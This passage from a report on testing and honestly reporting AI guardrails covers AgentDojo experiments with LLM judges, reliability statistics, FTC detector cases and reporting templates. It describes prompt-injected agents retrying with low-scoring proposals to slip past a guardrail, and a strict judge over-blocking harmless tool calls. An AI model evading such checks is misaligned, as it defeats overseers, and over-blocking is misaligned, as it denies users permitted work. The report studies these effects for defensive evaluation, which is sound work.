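- 60 get a low risk score, and 12 of these are violations.

A guardrail that blocks high-scoring proposals stops 32 violations and 8 harmless proposals. From these figures alone, an evaluator would expect 12 violations to get through. But all 40 blocked agents try again with low-scoring proposals. In the model, 24 of these are violations, and the guardrail allows them. In total, 36 violations get through, three times the expected number.

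A guardrail that kept a record of its first block could also block the second attempt. That would bring the violations back down to 12 but block another 16 harmless proposals. The model's numbers are invented, so they show only that retries can have an effect this large, and real agents may respond differently.

### Completed tasks with the guardrail on and off

To measure the effect on real agents, Ray ran an agent through 949 AgentDojo episodes without a guardrail and again with each of two prompted judges, one stricter than the other. The agent and both judges were small versions of Qwen2.5, a language model from Alibaba.

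| Guardrail | Tool calls blocked | Successful attacks | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| Lenient judge | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |
| Strict judge | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |

The strict judge stopped most attacks, but it also cut the number of completed tasks by about 29%. Its over-blocking was clearest in the 560 office episodes, where no attack succeeded even without a guardrail. It blocked 85% of tool calls in those episodes and reduced task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%.

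With the lenient judge, the overall drop in completed tasks is small enough to be due to chance. The drop may be larger on tasks in Slack, a workplace messaging service, where completions fell from 23 to 13 out of 105. That difference is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The share of blocked calls is a poor guide to the share of lost tasks. An agent can sometimes finish despite a block, by retrying or taking another route, and the strict judge blocked more than three-quarters of calls but stopped a much smaller share of tasks. A single wrong block could also prevent a whole task. The agent's low completion rate limits what the experiment can show, since a guardrail cannot cause a task to fail if the agent would have failed it anyway. A more capable agent might lose more tasks to blocks, or it might find more ways around them.

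Ray reran 389 episodes to compare the same tasks and attacks with and without each judge. Compared with no guardrail, 34 attacks went from succeeding to failing under the strict judge, and 5 went from failing to succeeding. Under the lenient judge, 29 went from succeeding to failing, and 22 went from failing to succeeding. Ray takes the new successes as proof that blocking can redirect an agent into a different attack.

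Some of these reversals may have another cause. In these 389 episodes, 45 attacks succeeded against the unguarded agent the first time and 38 in the rerun, so its behaviour varied even without a guardrail. Comparing two unguarded runs episode by episode would show how many reversals to expect from that variation alone. The drop from 38 successful attacks to 9 with the strict judge is too large for this variation to explain, but the lenient judge's figures of 29 and 22 could be mostly noise.

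A judge based on Google's Gemma-2-9B shows how much fixed-list and live results can differ. On the fixed list, it was among the better judges at separating AgentDojo's injections from its legitimate tasks, with an AUROC of 0.81. In live banking episodes, its most restrictive setting blocked 35% of tool calls and reduced task completion from 41% to 33%, but successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9 out of 144, a change well within chance. Retries may partly explain the difference between the two results. The inputs also differed, with written instructions in the fixed list and tool calls in the live test.

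## Certificates from outside bodies and legal limits on safety claims

Most customers cannot run a large guardrail test, so they rely on developers' claims. An outside auditor can check some of those claims, and a regulator can act against false ones. But an auditor's certificate covers only the requirements the auditor checked, which may not include an error rate.

### What the auditor checks

An audit against ISO/IEC 42001 examines a company's procedures for its AI work. These procedures might require staff to test each new guardrail, record its miss rate and get a manager's approval before release. An auditor could confirm that staff followed them for a guardrail that missed 40% of attacks, if the manager accepted that figure. The certificate still has some value to a customer, who can expect the test records to exist and ask to see them.

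Good procedures should make good products more likely, but it is hard to establish by how much. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider a development method that has met its reliability target on all n previous products. An observer who started with no idea of the method's success rate should expect it to succeed next time with probability

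(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

If ten out of ten earlier products met a target, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 92% probability that the next one will too. This calculation assumes that the new product resembles the old ones and that someone measured whether the old ones met the target, and a management-system certificate doesn't establish either.

A product conformity assessment compares the product itself with a specification. If the specification sets a maximum miss rate on a defined set of attacks, the assessor has to test the guardrail, and the result has the same statistical limits as any other test. If the specification only requires the developer to run a robustness test, a guardrail can conform whatever the result. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a useful claim of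 dependability must state explicitly what it covers.

The European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must declare the accuracy level and the metric in the instructions for use, but the Act sets no maximum miss rate. For most of the high-risk uses it lists, the provider assesses conformity itself, so a declaration of conformity need not involve an outside body. A guardrail would come under these rules mainly as part of a high-risk system. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover.

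### Why testing cannot demonstrate extremely low failure rates

Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants faced a similar problem decades ago, when software began to control equipment whose failure could kill people. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement that airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation, though that figure excluded software faults. They ask whether anyone could show that software met such a target.

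The formula for a clean result has a version for time. If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of none in t hours is e^(−λt). Setting this to 5% gives

t ≈ 3 ÷ λ

To show a failure rate of at most one per billion hours, a test must run for three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Even with 1,000 copies running at once, the test would take about 342 years.

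Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, they calculated that testers would wait an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, to see one failure if they ran a single copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies.

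Littlewood and Strigini also approach the problem through Bayesian statistics. If an observer starts with no knowledge of the failure rate and sees t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of a further t hours without one is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the software has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. Similarly, with a uniform prior on the miss rate, a guardrail that has caught 520 harmful prompts without a miss has just over a 50% chance of catching the next 520. Someone with good reason to trust the software could start from a stronger prior. But Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an observer who believes in a median of a million hours to the next failure after only 1,000 hours of testing must essentially have believed it before the test.

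Finding and fixing faults doesn't remove the difficulty. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose 3.7-fold between the 40th and 130th failures, but total testing time rose almost 12-fold. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and developers need further testing to be confident that it hasn't. Developers who patch a guardrail after each jailbreak face the same problem.

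Engineers also cannot avoid the problem by combining several less reliable programs. Suppose separate teams write three versions of a program, and the system fails only if at least two versions fail on the same input. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, the system fails about three times in a trillion runs. As with layered guardrails, this calculation is valid only if the failures are independent, and Butler and Finelli point out that nobody can establish independence at this level without observing extremely rare joint failures. In one experiment they describe, researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than they would expect if the versions failed independently.

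### What certifiers rely on instead

Aviation certifiers judge software mainly by how its developers built and checked it. The guidance that Littlewood and Strigini quote sets no numerical requirement for software errors, because methods of estimating such errors could not give enough confidence. It instead describes good engineering practice and the documents that developers should produce. Littlewood and Strigini regard this as a substitute for the missing evidence and say it provides far less assurance than is needed.

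Other standards do use statistical tests. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 recommends them but notes that they can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

The British nuclear industry's guidelines did not allow a safety analysis to assume that critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. If the plant needed to be safer than that, the designers had to add separate safety mechanisms. About 30,000 independent test demands without a failure would support that figure with 95% confidence, so testing a claim at that limit is feasible.

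The operator of an AI agent could do the same by assuming that its guardrail will miss some attacks and limiting the damage each miss can do. For example, a daily payment cap enforced by deterministic code limits the loss when a judge misses a fraudulent instruction.

In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, objects to relying on procedure alone. Ashmore argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require quantification, and a developer who merely follows the standard may miss chances to reduce risk. This supports measuring a guardrail's miss rate even when a certificate does not require it.

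### Whether guardrails need an aviation standard

A guardrail that keeps a shop's chatbot from swearing doesn't need to be as reliable as an aircraft's flight controls. Littlewood and Strigini say that reliability requirements depend on the application. Human surgeons make mistakes fairly often, for example, so even a moderately dependable surgical robot might reduce the risk to patients.

They also recommend a failure rate per hour for software that continuously controls something dangerous. For a safety system that acts only when another system becomes unsafe, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown, they suggest the probability of failure on demand. If each harmful item counts as a demand, this probability is the guardrail's miss rate.

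The tolerable miss rate depends on how many attacks arrive and how much harm each miss does. Suppose two guardrails each face 10,000 attacks a year. One blocks rude messages, and its operator can accept 100 misses a year, or 1%. A test with no misses on 299 independent prompts supports that limit. The other blocks help with mass-casualty weapons, and its operator wants no more than one miss in 100 years on average, or one in a million attacks. Supporting that limit takes about three million independent prompts with no misses. The operator can tolerate more misses if the model usually refuses such requests or if few answers would be useful to an attacker, but would need evidence for those assumptions too.

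Guardrails also have an advantage in testing speed. Butler and Finelli note that testers can sometimes demonstrate very low failure rates for a system that receives inputs slowly but can process them quickly. If the system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, their million-year wait falls to 1.3 years. They warn that few real-time systems qualify and that checking the answers may take longer than running the software. A guardrail can qualify because it can process a large test set in hours once someone has collected and labelled the attacks.

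In other ways, the comparison with older software is too favourable to guardrails. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that testers could not use results from one environment to predict reliability in another. A guardrail's environment includes people who deliberately look for inputs it misses, unlike the weather and worn machinery that a flight-control program has to handle.

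### What three companies claimed about their detectors

US law already restricts what companies may claim about detection, whether or not their product has a certificate. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brings cases against deceptive business practices, including performance claims that a company cannot support. Three of its recent cases concern products that, like guardrails, flag some inputs and let others through. All three companies settled, so the findings below are the FTC's allegations, not a court's conclusions.

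Evolv sells AI-powered weapons scanners, which the FTC says were in more than 800 American schools. According to the agency, Evolv claimed that the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless personal items, produce fewer false alarms than metal detectors and cut labour costs by 70%. In October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. If that means half of the students scanned, a school of 1,000 would have had about 500 false alarms each time everyone came in.

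Like a guardrail with an adjustable threshold, the scanners had a trade-off between detection and false alarms. Evolv might have been able to support a claim about detection at one setting and a claim about false alarms at another, but customers needed both to hold at the same setting. In 2023, the company introduced a setting meant to catch more knives, and acknowledged that the scanners would still miss some and would produce more false alarms.

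The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) attaches an order that bars Evolv from making claims about detection, false alarms or test results without "competent and reliable evidence". Qualified people must have gathered and evaluated that evidence objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. The order, which a court entered that December, also required Evolv to let certain schools cancel their contracts. FTC Commissioner Holyoak (2024) supported the complaint but opposed the cancellation right.

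IntelliVision advertised its facial recognition software as having one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and "zero gender or racial bias", and said that a photograph or video could not fool it. The FTC compared these claims with public test results from NIST. In December 2023, the software was not among the 100 best for false non-matches, which are failures to recognise that two images show the same person. Its error rates also differed by sex and region of birth.

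IntelliVision said it had trained the software on millions of faces, but the FTC alleged that it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them. The agency also found that the company had done too little testing to support its claim that the software couldn't be fooled. Of the claims in the three cases, this one is most like a developer's claim that no jailbreak can get past its guardrail, because both rule out any successful attempt. The order bars the company from making claims about effectiveness, accuracy or lack of bias without competent evidence. Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* dates the order to 8 January 2025.

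Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, mainly to marketers, and advertised 98.3% accuracy. The FTC's *Complaint* traces the figure to students in Norway, who built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis. They trained it to distinguish researchers' abstracts from ones written by ChatGPT, and the 98.3% came from academic text. On non-academic text, the students' best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written items. Workado did not itself test the model on the marketing copy its customers submitted.

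When it announced the case, the FTC said the tool was 53% accurate and "did no better than a coin toss". This confuses overall accuracy with the detection rate. The model caught 53.2% of AI-written text and missed 46.8%. A coin toss would also wrongly flag half of all human writing. If the 74.5% overall accuracy came from the same test and half the items were human-written, the model wrongly flagged only about 4% of them. Workado's claim was still far from the results on ordinary text.

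The FTC's *Decision and Order* of August 2025 requires Workado to have competent and reliable evidence for any claim about how well its products detect AI content. It must also notify its subscribers and keep detailed records of the tests it relies on, including:

- the test data, its sources and the mix of categories in it
- any steps taken to keep training data out of the test
- the reasons why the data suits the product's expected use
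- statistical analyses such as confusion matrices, which count each kind of correct and incorrect verdict

These records would let an investigator check for many of the problems that make guardrail results misleading, such as a test set that doesn't resemble real traffic. The order does not require Workado to publish them. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) described a requirement to post a statement of the supporting evidence online, but the final order does not include one.

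### How far these cases apply to guardrails

A guardrail developer would be doing much the same as Workado if it advertised a 98% catch rate from one public benchmark, then sold the product for a different kind of traffic. Promising to stop every attack while allowing all legitimate work would repeat Evolv's claim in another market. Evolv's customers included school systems, so its case also shows that the FTC doesn't act only for individual consumers.

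The orders bind only the companies named in them. Because the companies settled without admitting the allegations, no court decided how much testing would have been enough. The orders refer to standards "generally accepted in the relevant fields", but guardrail testers still disagree about basic matters such as what counts as one trial. A developer could defend a bound calculated from 520 prompts as ordinary practice, and an opponent could reply that the prompts came from a few templates and that no real attacker wrote them.

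Independent testing might settle some of these disputes. Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require it for Workado's detector, but the FTC declined. It replied that supporting evidence can include independent tests, but that the order already dealt adequately with the conduct in the complaint.

The Evolv and Workado orders set no maximum error rate. They regulate what the companies say about their products, so Workado could lawfully advertise a detector that misses 47% of AI-written text if it described that performance accurately and had evidence for it. A buyer who needs a guardrail with a particular miss rate would have to write that rate into the contract, along with the attacks, the setting and the over-blocking rate at which the developer must achieve it.

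## How to state what an evaluation does not establish

A published test result has to specify the attacks and the guardrail's setting, just as a contract that sets a miss rate does. Without these details, readers cannot tell which conclusions the result supports. The developer also has to name the particular conclusions that do not follow from the result. A general warning that "results may vary" doesn't help, because it is true of every test.

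### The parts of a complete claim

A complete claim about a guardrail has nine parts, and leaving out any of them invites a particular mistake.

| Part | What the developer should state | Mistake if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Version and setting | The guardrail's version, its threshold or instructions, and the model behind it | Applying the result to a different setting or an updated guardrail |
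| Event counted | Whether a failure is an allowed prompt or a harmful answer, who judged it, and how missing verdicts counted | Crediting the guardrail with the model's refusals |
| Trial unit | A prompt, a template, a task or a campaign | Treating 520 near-copies as 520 tests |
| Test distribution | Where the items came from and how the developer chose them | Assuming that the test resembles one's own traffic |
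| Attacker | Skill, time, number of attempts, and whether the attacker saw the verdicts | Extending a single-attempt result to persistent attackers |
| Counts | Failures and trials, as whole numbers | Giving 0 of 20 the same weight as 0 of 2,000 |
| Bound | The limit, the method and the confidence level | Taking the observed rate for the true one |
| Over-blocking | The same details for harmless items, at the same setting | Admiring a guardrail that blocks everything |
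| Expiry | The changes that would void the result | Relying on the result after an update |

Developers control only some of the changes that void a result. They know when they replace the guardrail's model, but they may not notice when attackers switch to a new method, so a claim should also give the dates of the test and the next one.

Most of this information exists at the time of the test but gets lost afterwards. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (Grynets, Pochernina and colleagues, 2026) recommends storing each score with its sample size, denominator, configuration, model, run and time. A developer can then copy most of a complete claim from these records.

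### Which claims a clean result permits

Kaur uses the formulas for clean results to build a table of permitted claims. Each column is a failure rate the tester wants to rule out. Each cell gives the number of independent prompts that must be run without a failure to support the claim.

| Claim | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rate has some 95% upper bound | any number | any number | any number | any number |
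| The odds of an acceptable rate have doubled | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A system this bad would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean result | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds of an acceptable rate have risen tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds of an acceptable rate have risen a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

To use the table, a developer decides which miss rate would be unacceptable and finds the strongest claim in that column that the test was large enough to support. After 520 harmful prompts without a miss, a developer worried about a 1% miss rate may claim a tenfold rise in the odds, but one worried about a 0.01% miss rate may claim only the upper bound of 0.57%. Kaur argues that the second developer should publish that bound instead of reporting that the test found no harmful outputs.

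The first row applies to any number of prompts because it doesn't specify a bound. Ten prompts without a miss give an upper bound of 26%, which is valid but nearly useless. The third row is the same kind of claim with a specific upper bound of 1%, which is supported by 299 prompts without a miss.

The rows about odds are easier to misuse. They compare the rate in the column with a rate half as large, so a tenfold rise in the 1% column means that the odds of the rate being 0.5% rather than 1% have risen tenfold. Both rates may be far too high for a guardrail against weapons instructions, but a developer who chooses the column after seeing the result could still advertise "ten times the odds of safety". Kaur recommends that developers register the harm categories, target rates, sampling method and decision criteria before they decide on deployment, which would make it harder to choose a column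 to suit the result.

### Kaur's reporting template

Kaur also proposes a template with 22 fields, which a developer would complete for each model and each category of harm. They fall into eight groups:

| Subject | Fields |
|---|---|
| The test | Harm category and threat model; how the testers tried to cause failures; trial unit |
| Counts | Number of trials; number of failures; responses per prompt |
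| Dependence | Correlation within groups of prompts; effective sample size |
| Bounds | Exact upper bound on the real count; second bound from a model of the dependence |
| Power | Smallest difference the test was meant to detect; chance of detecting it |
| Weight of evidence | Required likelihood ratio, with the costs and prior odds behind it; chance of breaking an unsafe system; chance of breaking an acceptable one; evidence per trial; likelihood ratio achieved |
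| Reach | Distance from each kind of deployment traffic; consistency across rewordings; success of attack types held back from development |
| Conclusion | Strongest permitted claim; whether the rate of concern is too low for any feasible test |

The counts matter most, and both must use the same trial unit. The template also includes the number of responses per prompt because some evaluations count only prompts. The Claude 2 card, for example, counted 4 flagged prompts out of 328 but not the harmful responses.

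The developer must choose the smallest difference of interest before running the test. Otherwise, a developer who found no difference could choose a value so large that the test would almost certainly have detected it, and then report high power.

For red-team campaigns, the template requires both the chance of breaking an unsafe system and the chance of breaking an acceptable one. Kaur measures the evidence per trial in bits. Each bit doubles the odds, so a failed campaign that changes the odds by a factor of nine provides 3.17 bits.

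The fields on reach cover attacks that differ from the test prompts. A guardrail might block a request in its usual form but allow it in the past tense, in another language, in code or as part of a role-play. Reporting the success rate of each version gives readers some idea of whether the guardrail detects the harm or only the phrasing.

According to Kaur, the final field has no equivalent in current practice. If the rate of concern is too low for any feasible test, the developer should state that clean results cannot certify this category and name the other evidence for the safety claim.

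Kaur writes that laboratories already hold all the data this requires, which is true of the counts but doubtful for several other fields. Kaur acknowledges, for example, that the chance of breaking an acceptable system is hard to estimate. A laboratory also needs a source of attack types that were held back from development.

The template is designed for models, so a guardrail developer would need to add fields for the guardrail's setting, how missing verdicts are treated, the over-blocking rate, and the changes that void the result. Without the over-blocking rate, a guardrail that blocks everything could have excellent figures.

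Current disclosures fall well short of this standard. Kaur reviewed nine language-model documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published between 2023 and 2025. Only one result included both the exact number of failures and the exact number of trials for a yes-or-no measure of harm. None of the documents reported the correlation between related prompts. Kaur does not identify that result, though the Claude 2 figure fits the description.

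Kaur calls this review preliminary and is developing the full audit separately. The paper doesn't explain how Kaur selected the nine documents or list the results examined, so another reviewer could not easily check the count. The newest document dates from May 2025, and all nine describe models, not separate guardrails. The finding is a good reason to check whether newer reports give denominators, but it does not show how many omit them.

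### Scope statements in four papers

A useful scope statement names a conclusion that readers might draw and explains why the evidence doesn't support it, unlike a generic disclaimer, which could appear in any paper.

Most of the limitations that Ali and colleagues state for BioFirewall, their guardrail for genome-editing plans, are useful. When they reworded the free text around a plan, the verdict did not change. They expected this, because the guardrail removes that text before checking the plan. They state that the result does not establish end-to-end security, because they did not test the software that converts a request into a plan, the adapter that fills in the plan's fields, the operator's settings or what happens after approval. Without that statement, readers might conclude that attackers cannot manipulate the system. A buyer could also use the list of untested parts to plan further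 tests.

The BioFirewall paper specifies what checking the system's log of past decisions can and cannot detect. Each entry is linked to the one before it, so a checker can detect accidental damage and tampering by ordinary users. An administrator who controls both the log and the checker could still rewrite the log unnoticed, unless someone publishes the latest link elsewhere.

Ali and colleagues also limit their bound on wrongly refused plans to the plans they tested. They are less careful in their introduction, where they claim that no language-model judge offers a bound of this kind. Anyone could run a judge on the same 288 plans and apply the same formula.

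Wang calls his ZeroGate intervals descriptive because he wrote the scenarios to check selected authorisation rules, and they do not estimate accuracy over an independently labelled population. To keep different kinds of evidence apart, he labels results as measured, controlled, illustrative or proposed.

Wang is clearest about the scope of his results when he discusses speed. With 32 workers, approving actions in advance cut the 95th-percentile time for the final check from 334 milliseconds to about 10, but the average time for the whole process rose from 484 milliseconds to 2,013 because prepared actions had to wait. He writes that the results support a shorter final step and not a faster workflow, which a reader could wrongly infer from the first figure alone.

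In *Trust Is Not a Score*, Zabolotnii (2026) tested a gate that checks file changes proposed by a coding agent. The gate wrongly refused 2 of 87 harmless changes. He notes that this result does not show how much disruption a strict gate would cause, since he did not measure delays, reviewers' queues or denied service. The exact formula would give a 95% upper bound of 7.1%, but that bound would not apply to any wider population, because he constructed the cases one by one instead of sampling real changes.

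Zabolotnii tested how much his warning about missed attacks matters. The gate at first allowed 7 of 87 harmful changes, then none after he extended its rules. Taken at face value, zero misses in 87 cases gives an upper bound of 3.4% on the miss rate. But when OpenAI's Codex wrote new cases without seeing the gate, the gate allowed 35 of 79 harmful ones. Zabolotnii reviewed those 35 and removed the ones he considered faulty or outside the gate's scope, which left 16 misses in 62, or 26%. Even 26% may be too low, because he reviewed only the cases the gate had allowed. He concludes that the earlier zeros measured the gate's "own vocabulary, not its coverage".

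Grynets and colleagues' warning that a tested property "does not establish production reliability" is the closest to a generic disclaimer. It is correct, but so it would be in almost any software paper. Their guardrail test had only 29 cases. Even if all 29 had been harmful and the guardrail had caught every one, the upper bound on its miss rate would have been 9.8%. Giving that figure would have explained much better why the rates should not be used as production rates. Elsewhere they warn more specifically that structural similarity to a reference does not establish equivalent meaning.

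### What official guidance asks for

NIST published two relevant documents in early 2026. Both cover testing language models in general, and neither requires guardrail developers to publish anything.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft NIST AI 800-2 as a set of preliminary, voluntary practices for choosing automated benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*, the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors, qualifying claims and not overgeneralising. One of its practices is titled "Report Qualified Claims". The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) objects that the draft overlooks non-technical readers and the events that should trigger a new evaluation.

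The second document, NIST AI 800-3, covers statistical models. Its main distinction, as summarised in NIST's *New Report*, is between benchmark accuracy, which is a system's performance on the questions in the test, and generalised accuracy, which is its performance on the larger population of similar questions. NIST wants evaluators to state which one they are estimating, adopt an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions.

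If a guardrail always gives the same verdict on the same prompt and catches all 520 prompts in a test, its miss rate on those prompts is exactly 0%, barring labelling errors. The 0.57% bound applies to the miss rate on other prompts from the same source. Buyers need to know about those other prompts, so reporting only "0% missed" is not enough, even though the figure is correct for the tested prompts.

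NIST also demonstrates a method that estimates each question's difficulty and each system's ability together, using results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. The method often gives narrower intervals than simple averages but depends on more assumptions. It would add little to a single guardrail test with no misses, because the results contain no information about which prompts are harder.

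In July 2026, government bodies from ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, published *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators that builds on the AI 800-2 draft. The Network asks evaluators to define exactly what they are measuring, acknowledge what they have excluded, and check automated grading against human judgements on a representative sample. But the guide excludes safeguard testing, red-teaming and the interpretation of results, the subjects on which a guardrail developer most needs advice.

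NIST has since issued drafts on other kinds of evaluation. An August draft helps organisations design their own tests (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026). In November, NIST requested comments on a draft about measuring how much AI systems help people carry out tasks (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which US agencies must now call AI in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

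### One result written three ways

Suppose a guardrail misses none of 520 harmful prompts and blocks 4 of 200 harmless ones. The developer's marketing team might write:

> Our certified guardrail stops 100% of attacks without getting in the way of legitimate users.

"Certified" means nothing here without a certifier, a standard or a bound. "100% of attacks" extends a result from 520 prompts to every prompt anyone might write. The claim about legitimate users contradicts the test, in which the guardrail blocked 2% of harmless prompts.

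A cautious lawyer might replace this with:

> The guardrail performed strongly in internal testing. No safety system is perfect, and real-world performance may vary.

The second sentence is true, but a developer whose guardrail missed half of all attacks could publish it too. Readers cannot tell from it whether to worry about other languages, repeated attempts or wrongly blocked customers. The lawyer has also removed the counts, so the new version is less informative than the test result alone.

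An exact statement needs some details about how the developer ran the test, which are invented here:

> Version 3.2 of the guardrail, at a threshold of 0.60, missed none of 520 harmful English prompts. In July 2026 we drew these at random from prompts that people had submitted to our bug bounty since January, and we used none of them to build or adjust the guardrail. We sent each prompt once and counted it as one trial. A miss is any prompt that the guardrail allowed, whatever the model then answered. The exact 95% upper bound on the miss rate for the bug bounty submissions is 0.57%. At the same threshold, the guardrail blocked 4 of 200 harmless messages drawn at random from June's customer traffic (2%, with an upper bound of 4.5%). We did not test other languages, images or attackers who revise a prompt after a block, so the bounds do not cover such attacks. Neither bound applies after a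 change to the guardrail's model, instructions or threshold. We will repeat the test by January 2027.

This statement is simpler because the developer sampled the 520 prompts at random. If the developer had written them from 52 templates, it would also need to report the bound with each template counted as one trial, which is 5.6%. A buyer who wants 95% confidence that the miss rate and the over-blocking rate are both below their limits should use slightly higher limits, 0.71% for the miss rate and 5.0% for the over-blocking rate.

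### A short form that keeps the limits

One objection is that few people will read a paragraph that long. Customers see a line on a product page and journalists quote one sentence, so most readers will never see limits that appear only in the full statement.

The developer can publish the full statement for auditors and use a short form everywhere else:

> Guardrail 3.2, at threshold 0.60, missed 0 of 520 single-attempt English bug-bounty attacks (95% upper bound 0.57%) and blocked 4 of 200 harmless customer messages (upper bound 4.5%). We did not test other languages, images or repeated attempts. These figures no longer apply if the model, instructions or threshold change.

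The first sentence contains both error rates and describes the attacks as "single-attempt", "English" and "bug-bounty". Anyone who quotes the whole sentence also quotes its main limits, which would be much easier to cut if they were in a separate disclaimer.

The short form leaves out the sampling dates, the definition of a miss and the retest date. An auditor needs these to check the result, but a buyer can avoid the worst mistakes without them. The developer should still include the denominators, the bounds, the over-blocking result and the untested conditions most likely to matter to the buyer. The list of untested conditions should start with "other languages" for a product sold in several countries, and might start with instructions hidden in attachments for an agent that reads email.

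When the trial unit is in dispute, the short form should give the higher bound or both bounds. For example, if the bound is 0.57% when counting prompts and 5.6% when counting templates, a developer who prints only 0.57% leaves the most important qualification where few people will read it.

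## How wording and reported limits change what readers conclude

A developer who reports an upper bound and a list of untested conditions assumes that readers will use them, but readers might ignore them, distrust a sound result because of them, or feel reassured by the developer's openness without reasoning any better. An experiment could test this directly by giving different people different descriptions of the same guardrail test and comparing their conclusions. A literature search found no such experiment, either for miss rates and over-blocking rates or for AI safety evaluations in general. Studies of certification labels, chatbot warnings, medical abstracts and official statistics provide only indirect evidence, because the readers in those studies were making different decisions.

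### How usable safety reports are

In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, a US opinion poll, 89% of adults supported requiring AI companies to publish safety-test results for their most powerful systems. Publishing results does little for people who cannot interpret them. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) argues that developers and researchers rarely present benchmark results in a form outsiders can use, and proposes something like a food nutrition label. According to *Evaluation Cards* (2026), readers also cannot reliably tell what an AI evaluation report leaves out. It proposes a single record for each evaluation, displayed differently to researchers and to other readers.

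*Impact Assessment Card* (2025) comes closest to testing such formats. It compared a report with a short card about the risks and benefits of an AI use. The 235 participants were 65 developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public. On a usability scale from 0 to 100, developers gave the card 67 and the report 59, and compliance experts gave them 69 and 58. Some participants found the card too simple for complex decisions. The scores measure ease of use, so they don't show whether either format misleads readers.

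### Whether certification labels raise trust

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues surveyed 302 people chosen to match the Swiss population in age and gender. Each person picked one low-stakes use of AI, such as recommending music, and one high-stakes use, such as screening job applicants. They rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 100, learned about a certification label, and rated the same AI again as if it had the label. Average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for the high-stakes uses and from 66.7 to 73.3 for the low-stakes ones.

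Everyone saw the label between the two ratings, so some of the rise may come from people guessing what the researchers hoped to find. The label covered security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment, but not the AI's accuracy. Some of the 12 people interviewed separately pointed this out and worried that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust".

Later experiments compared different people who did or did not see a label, and they disagree. In *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), seals generally had no effect on trust, though trust did rise among people who trusted the organisation behind the seal. de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, found clear increases in three experiments with fictional AI systems. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, found none. The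 studies used different scales, so this table gives each change as a share of the full scale:

| Study | Participants | Label | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scharowski and colleagues, high stakes | 302, before and after | Certification | +9% |
| Scharowski and colleagues, low stakes | 302, before and after | Certification | +7% |
| de Almeida and colleagues, experiment 1 | 128 in two groups | Simple | +16% |
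| de Almeida and colleagues, experiment 2 | 232 in three groups | Simple | +34% |
| de Almeida and colleagues, experiment 2 | 232 in three groups | Detailed | +44% |
| de Almeida and colleagues, experiment 3 | 846 in four groups | Detailed | +13% to +14% |
| Tausch and colleagues | 259 in two groups | Certified | about −3% |
| Tausch and colleagues | 262 in two groups | Mathematically verified | about −3% |

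The figures for de Almeida and colleagues measure trust in the system's competence. Their first two experiments used the same simple label and the same hiring system, yet the effect was twice as large in the second, a difference too big to put down to chance. Both recruited participants mainly through social media and direct messages. The third experiment found the smallest effect, and it is probably the best guide because its sample was chosen to represent the UK population.

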